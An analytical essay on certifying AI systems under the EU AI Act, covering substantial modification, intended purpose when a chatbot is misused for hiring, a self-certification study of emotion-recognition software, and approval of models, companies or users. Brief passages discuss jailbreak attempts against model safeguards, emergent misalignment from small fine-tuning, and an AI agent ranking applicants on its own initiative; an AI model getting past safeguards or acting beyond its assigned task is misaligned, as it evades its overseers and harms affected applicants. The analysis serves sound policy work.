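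A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. It requires a new conformity assessment. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a research centre whose members include Microsoft and Apple, Schnurr (2026) imagines a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer extends the tool to all its vacancies or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model.

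Whether a change requires reassessment depends largely on what the original assessment anticipated, so a provider can avoid later reassessments by defining the scope broadly at the start. This is reasonable only if the evidence is equally broad. If nobody has tested the tool on applications for management jobs, listing those jobs in the paperwork doesn't show that it can rank the applicants fairly. Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, as Japan's security scheme does by comparing each version with the first.

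The rule for modified models is much looser. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that trains someone else's model further becomes the provider of a new model only if the further training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24, or 33 times the amount the Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Yet the experiments on emergent misalignment changed GPT-4o's behaviour with just 6,000 examples. The rule sensibly spares small companies from documenting a model they did not train, but it can't be used to judge whether the old safety evidence still applies.

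### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells a general chatbot whose terms forbid using it for hiring. After the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027, an employer pastes in 200 CVs anyway, asks for a ranking and interviews the top ten.

Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains that the main test is whether the system "materially influences" a decision about a person. Tools that score, filter or rank candidates normally do, but tools that only spot duplicate applications or schedule interviews may not. An employer can't avoid the rules by splitting the work between several tools, because the assessment must cover their combined effect.

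Each party's legal duties depend on how the provider describes the chatbot. The EU AI Act defines intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a broadly marketed system as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes those uses.

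| Question | All the seller's materials exclude hiring | The terms exclude hiring, but the advertising promotes it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot high-risk as sold? | No | Yes, under the draft guidelines |
| Who is the provider of the high-risk system? | The employer, because it changed the purpose | The seller |
| What does the seller owe? | No help with the employer's assessment, though any duties for the model continue | A provider's full duties |
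| What does the employer owe? | A provider's full duties, including a conformity assessment | A user's lighter duties, such as human oversight |

If the exclusion is consistent, the employer has to assess a system it did not build, and the seller can refuse to hand over the documents. Another part of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. That part has no exemption for suppliers who ruled out high-risk uses, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether they must still cooperate. An employer in this position would do better to buy a tool that someone has assessed for hiring, or to rank the applicants by hand.

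Lawyers disagree about how far a seller can protect itself. Dessislava Savova of Clifford Chance argued that designing a system for a purpose is different from failing to prevent its use for that purpose, which would leave most of the responsibility with the employer. Her view appears in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, a reprint of a January 2025 article written before the draft guidelines. DLA Piper also thinks the user of a multi-purpose system defines its purpose, but it reads the guidelines as creating a presumption against sellers who market their products broadly. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) is stricter and says generic contractual exclusions will not work.

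The Act's wording favours the stricter view, because its definition covers sales materials as well as contracts. But a seller that excludes hiring in both has a strong case. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

It is also unclear whether one employee's misuse would make the whole company a provider. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry called these provisions a "massive time bomb" because a company could take on a provider's duties without knowing it. The fine for neglecting them can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The question is harder with an AI agent, which might use its access to a company's files to compare job applicants as one step in a larger task, even though nobody decided to use it for hiring. Schnurr considers Article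 25 poorly suited to this case because the article assumes that someone chose the new purpose.

Terms of use are the weakest way to keep a system within its scope, and the Act doesn't make clear whether the seller must back them with technical limits. Regulators should expect such limits where they are practical, because an assessor can test them. For example, the seller could add a filter to block ranking requests, and an assessor could measure how many get through.

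### Two attempts to certify a real system

The law also requires someone to turn its general requirements into tests. Autischer and colleagues tried this using a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They applied it to publicly available emotion-recognition software that other developers had built. The software was used in an art installation that films a viewer's face and changes the on-screen story to suit the viewer's expression.

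The catalogue covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers examined only reliability and fairness, and the system did not pass. Its reliability needed better testing and documentation. They could not establish its fairness because nobody had decided which groups of people to compare or how. The original developers had moved on, so the researchers had to assume which version of the model the installation used, and nobody could repair the faults they found.

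Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the model in a follow-up, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, so that they could improve it. Their first version chose the right emotion from four options 54% of the time, but its average confidence was only about 27%, barely above the 25% of a model that assigns equal probability to all four. The accuracy figures in the original documentation did not show this problem, and the researchers found it only by running tests.

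The improved model reached 68% accuracy, above the 60% minimum, with 79% confidence. Accuracy differed by up to 8 percentage points between racial groups, which the researchers considered acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only 46%. The researchers accepted this too because older people were not the installation's main audience, but said other uses would require a better result. The same model could therefore be acceptable in an art installation but not in a care home, which is a good argument for approving uses rather than models.

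The improved system passed for reliability and fairness, but the researchers assessed their own work and did not examine the other four subjects. The pass also had no legal force, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. Harmonised standards are official European standards, and the law presumes that a product that meets one complies with the matching requirements. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, they had published one, on quality management for providers of AI systems. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Developers can follow a code of practice instead, but this doesn't give them the same presumption of compliance.

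The improved model was also far easier to assess than a chatbot would be, because it has about 300,000 parameters and can give only four answers.

### Three alternatives to approving the use

Regulators could approve the model, the company that makes it or the people who use it. The table compares these options on the four conditions for a meaningful certificate.

| Condition | Approving the model | Approving the company | Approving the user |
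|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is precise enough to be false | Yes, if the tests and pass marks are fixed | Partly, because it concerns procedures | Yes, if the entry criteria are public |
| The evidence supports it | Partly, because testers can miss an ability | Fairly well for procedures, poorly for products | Well for identity, poorly for intentions |
| Someone can enforce its limits | Yes, until anyone can download the model | Yes, if buyers or regulators insist on the certificate | Yes, if the provider hosts the model |
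| It is still true when people rely on it | Only until the model or its tools change | Often, because procedures change more slowly than models | Until staff or their aims change |

### Approving the model

Approving a model means testing it before release for abilities that would be dangerous in any product, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could set limits on acceptable risk, have testers attack the model to find dangerous abilities, and use the results to decide whether to go ahead. The EU requires similar tests for models with systemic risk. The developer must also notify the Commission, but does not need its approval to release the model.

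The evidence is weaker than it is for letters. If 300 attempts to get past a model's safeguards fail, the rule of three suggests that similar attempts succeed less than about 1% of the time. But at a rate close to 1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts could succeed about ten times and then share the method that worked. Attackers also look for methods that the testers didn't try.

Approval before release also requires a clear definition of release. Developers already put unfinished models on public comparison websites, show them to some users of existing products, and lend them to selected customers. Schnurr finds it unclear which of these activities the AI Act treats as research. Under the Act's *Recital 97*, the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for research and prototyping before they reach the market. The internal prototype that OpenAI held mainly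 responsible for the Hugging Face attack might therefore have fallen outside the rules on models as well as the rules on uses.

A dangerous-capability test also couldn't show the employer whether the chatbot ranks applicants fairly, because a model that can't help someone build a bomb may still be biased towards men's CVs.

Barrett and colleagues support testing models because some failures and misuses could cause harm across many products at once. Critics such as Wang and colleagues prefer to regulate uses because, they argue, a model's technical properties are a poor way to predict harm. The two positions are compatible if regulators reserve model approval for a short list of severe dangers and rely on rules about use for tasks such as hiring and writing discharge letters.

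### Approving the company

A company can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023. An auditor checks whether the company has working procedures for tasks such as assessing risks and correcting problems. Autischer and colleagues stress that the standard is not a technical specification for any individual system, and that certification does not establish compliance with the AI Act.

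The EU's rules for models also cover how companies are organised. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers who follow the code must assign people to oversee risks, own them, monitor them and provide assurance about them. Developers must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. An outside auditor could check most of this fairly easily, but would find it harder to judge from an organisation chart whether the people responsible can stop a profitable release.

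On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will hire these auditors before the minimum standards for internal controls exist, because those are not due until 31 January 2027. They will also be choosing their own assessors, as suppliers do under Common Criteria.

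The main advantage of approving the company is that the approval still applies when the model changes. If an auditor confirms that a developer always tests new versions and warns its customers, that finding can remain useful through several releases. The developer also avoids a separate inspection of every product, which may help explain why companies accept this kind of approval.

But good procedures can produce a bad product. A certified company might require its staff to test hiring tools for bias, follow that rule, and still sell a tool that ranks older applicants too low because the test covered only sex and race. The certificate would accurately describe the company's procedures, but an employer would be wrong to treat it as evidence that the tool ranks applicants fairly.

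### Approving the user

Under vetted access, a provider gives some abilities only to people or organisations it has checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

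This arrangement shows a weakness in approving models. A certificate for the underlying model would apply equally to both products, although they differ in what an unvetted user can do with them. That difference comes from the safeguards and the list of approved customers, neither of which is part of the model.

Supporters of vetted access point out that how much harm an answer does often depends on who asked for it. A security team, for example, needs to find flaws in its own software, and a model that refused to help anyone find them would leave the team less able to defend itself. The provider can also record what approved customers do and close the accounts of any who misuse the model.

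Vetting is better at establishing who people are than what they will do. A qualified researcher may have bad intentions, or a thief may steal the researcher's password. Vetting can also exclude capable people who work alone or for small organisations and lack the right paperwork. It is less useful if equally capable models are freely available elsewhere, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to be.

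An approved user can also choose an unsuitable use. A biomedical laboratory with access to Mythos 5.2 could use it to rank job applicants, and the laboratory's scientific credentials would not make the ranking fair. User approval suits doctors better, because their licence certifies the judgement they need to prescribe a medicine off-label.

### Combining the checks

These approvals answer different questions, so a hiring tool could reasonably need all of them:

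1. The model's developer tests it for severe dangers and names the version it tested.
2. An outside auditor checks that the developer warns its customers before changing that version.
3. The company that builds the hiring tool tests its rankings for the jobs and applicants it is meant for.
4. The employer lets only trained recruiters use the tool and monitors whom it recommends.

Combining checks is safer only if each party knows what the others have tested. Suppose the developer reports that it tested the model for bias, but it checked only whether the model insults particular groups. The builder of a CV-ranking tool assumes that this test covers bias in ranking CVs, and tests only whether the rankings match recruiters' choices. The employer sees both reports and assumes that the rankings are fair, although nobody has checked how the tool ranks equally qualified men and women.

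A gap can also appear after every check has been done properly. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. Both have passed their own assessments. The supplier of the risk system then releases an improvement that its change plan allows. Suppose the improvement moves 50 patients a year from high risk to low. The alarm system would be slower to warn about those patients, although nobody had changed it and its certificate was still accurate.

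Contracts can close some of these gaps. Under Article 25, the written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. The EU's AI Office may publish template terms for these agreements. For the hiring tool, the agreement should name the model version, list the tests the developer ran and require notice before any change. FDA master files could serve a similar purpose for medical devices, if developers chose to provide them.

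Such agreements work less well when the companies have no contract with each other. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines. In Schnurr's hospital, the two suppliers may never have dealt with each other, and only the hospital knows it has connected their products. The hospital would have to ask to be told about each update to the risk system, then test the alarms with the new scores before using the update in patient care.
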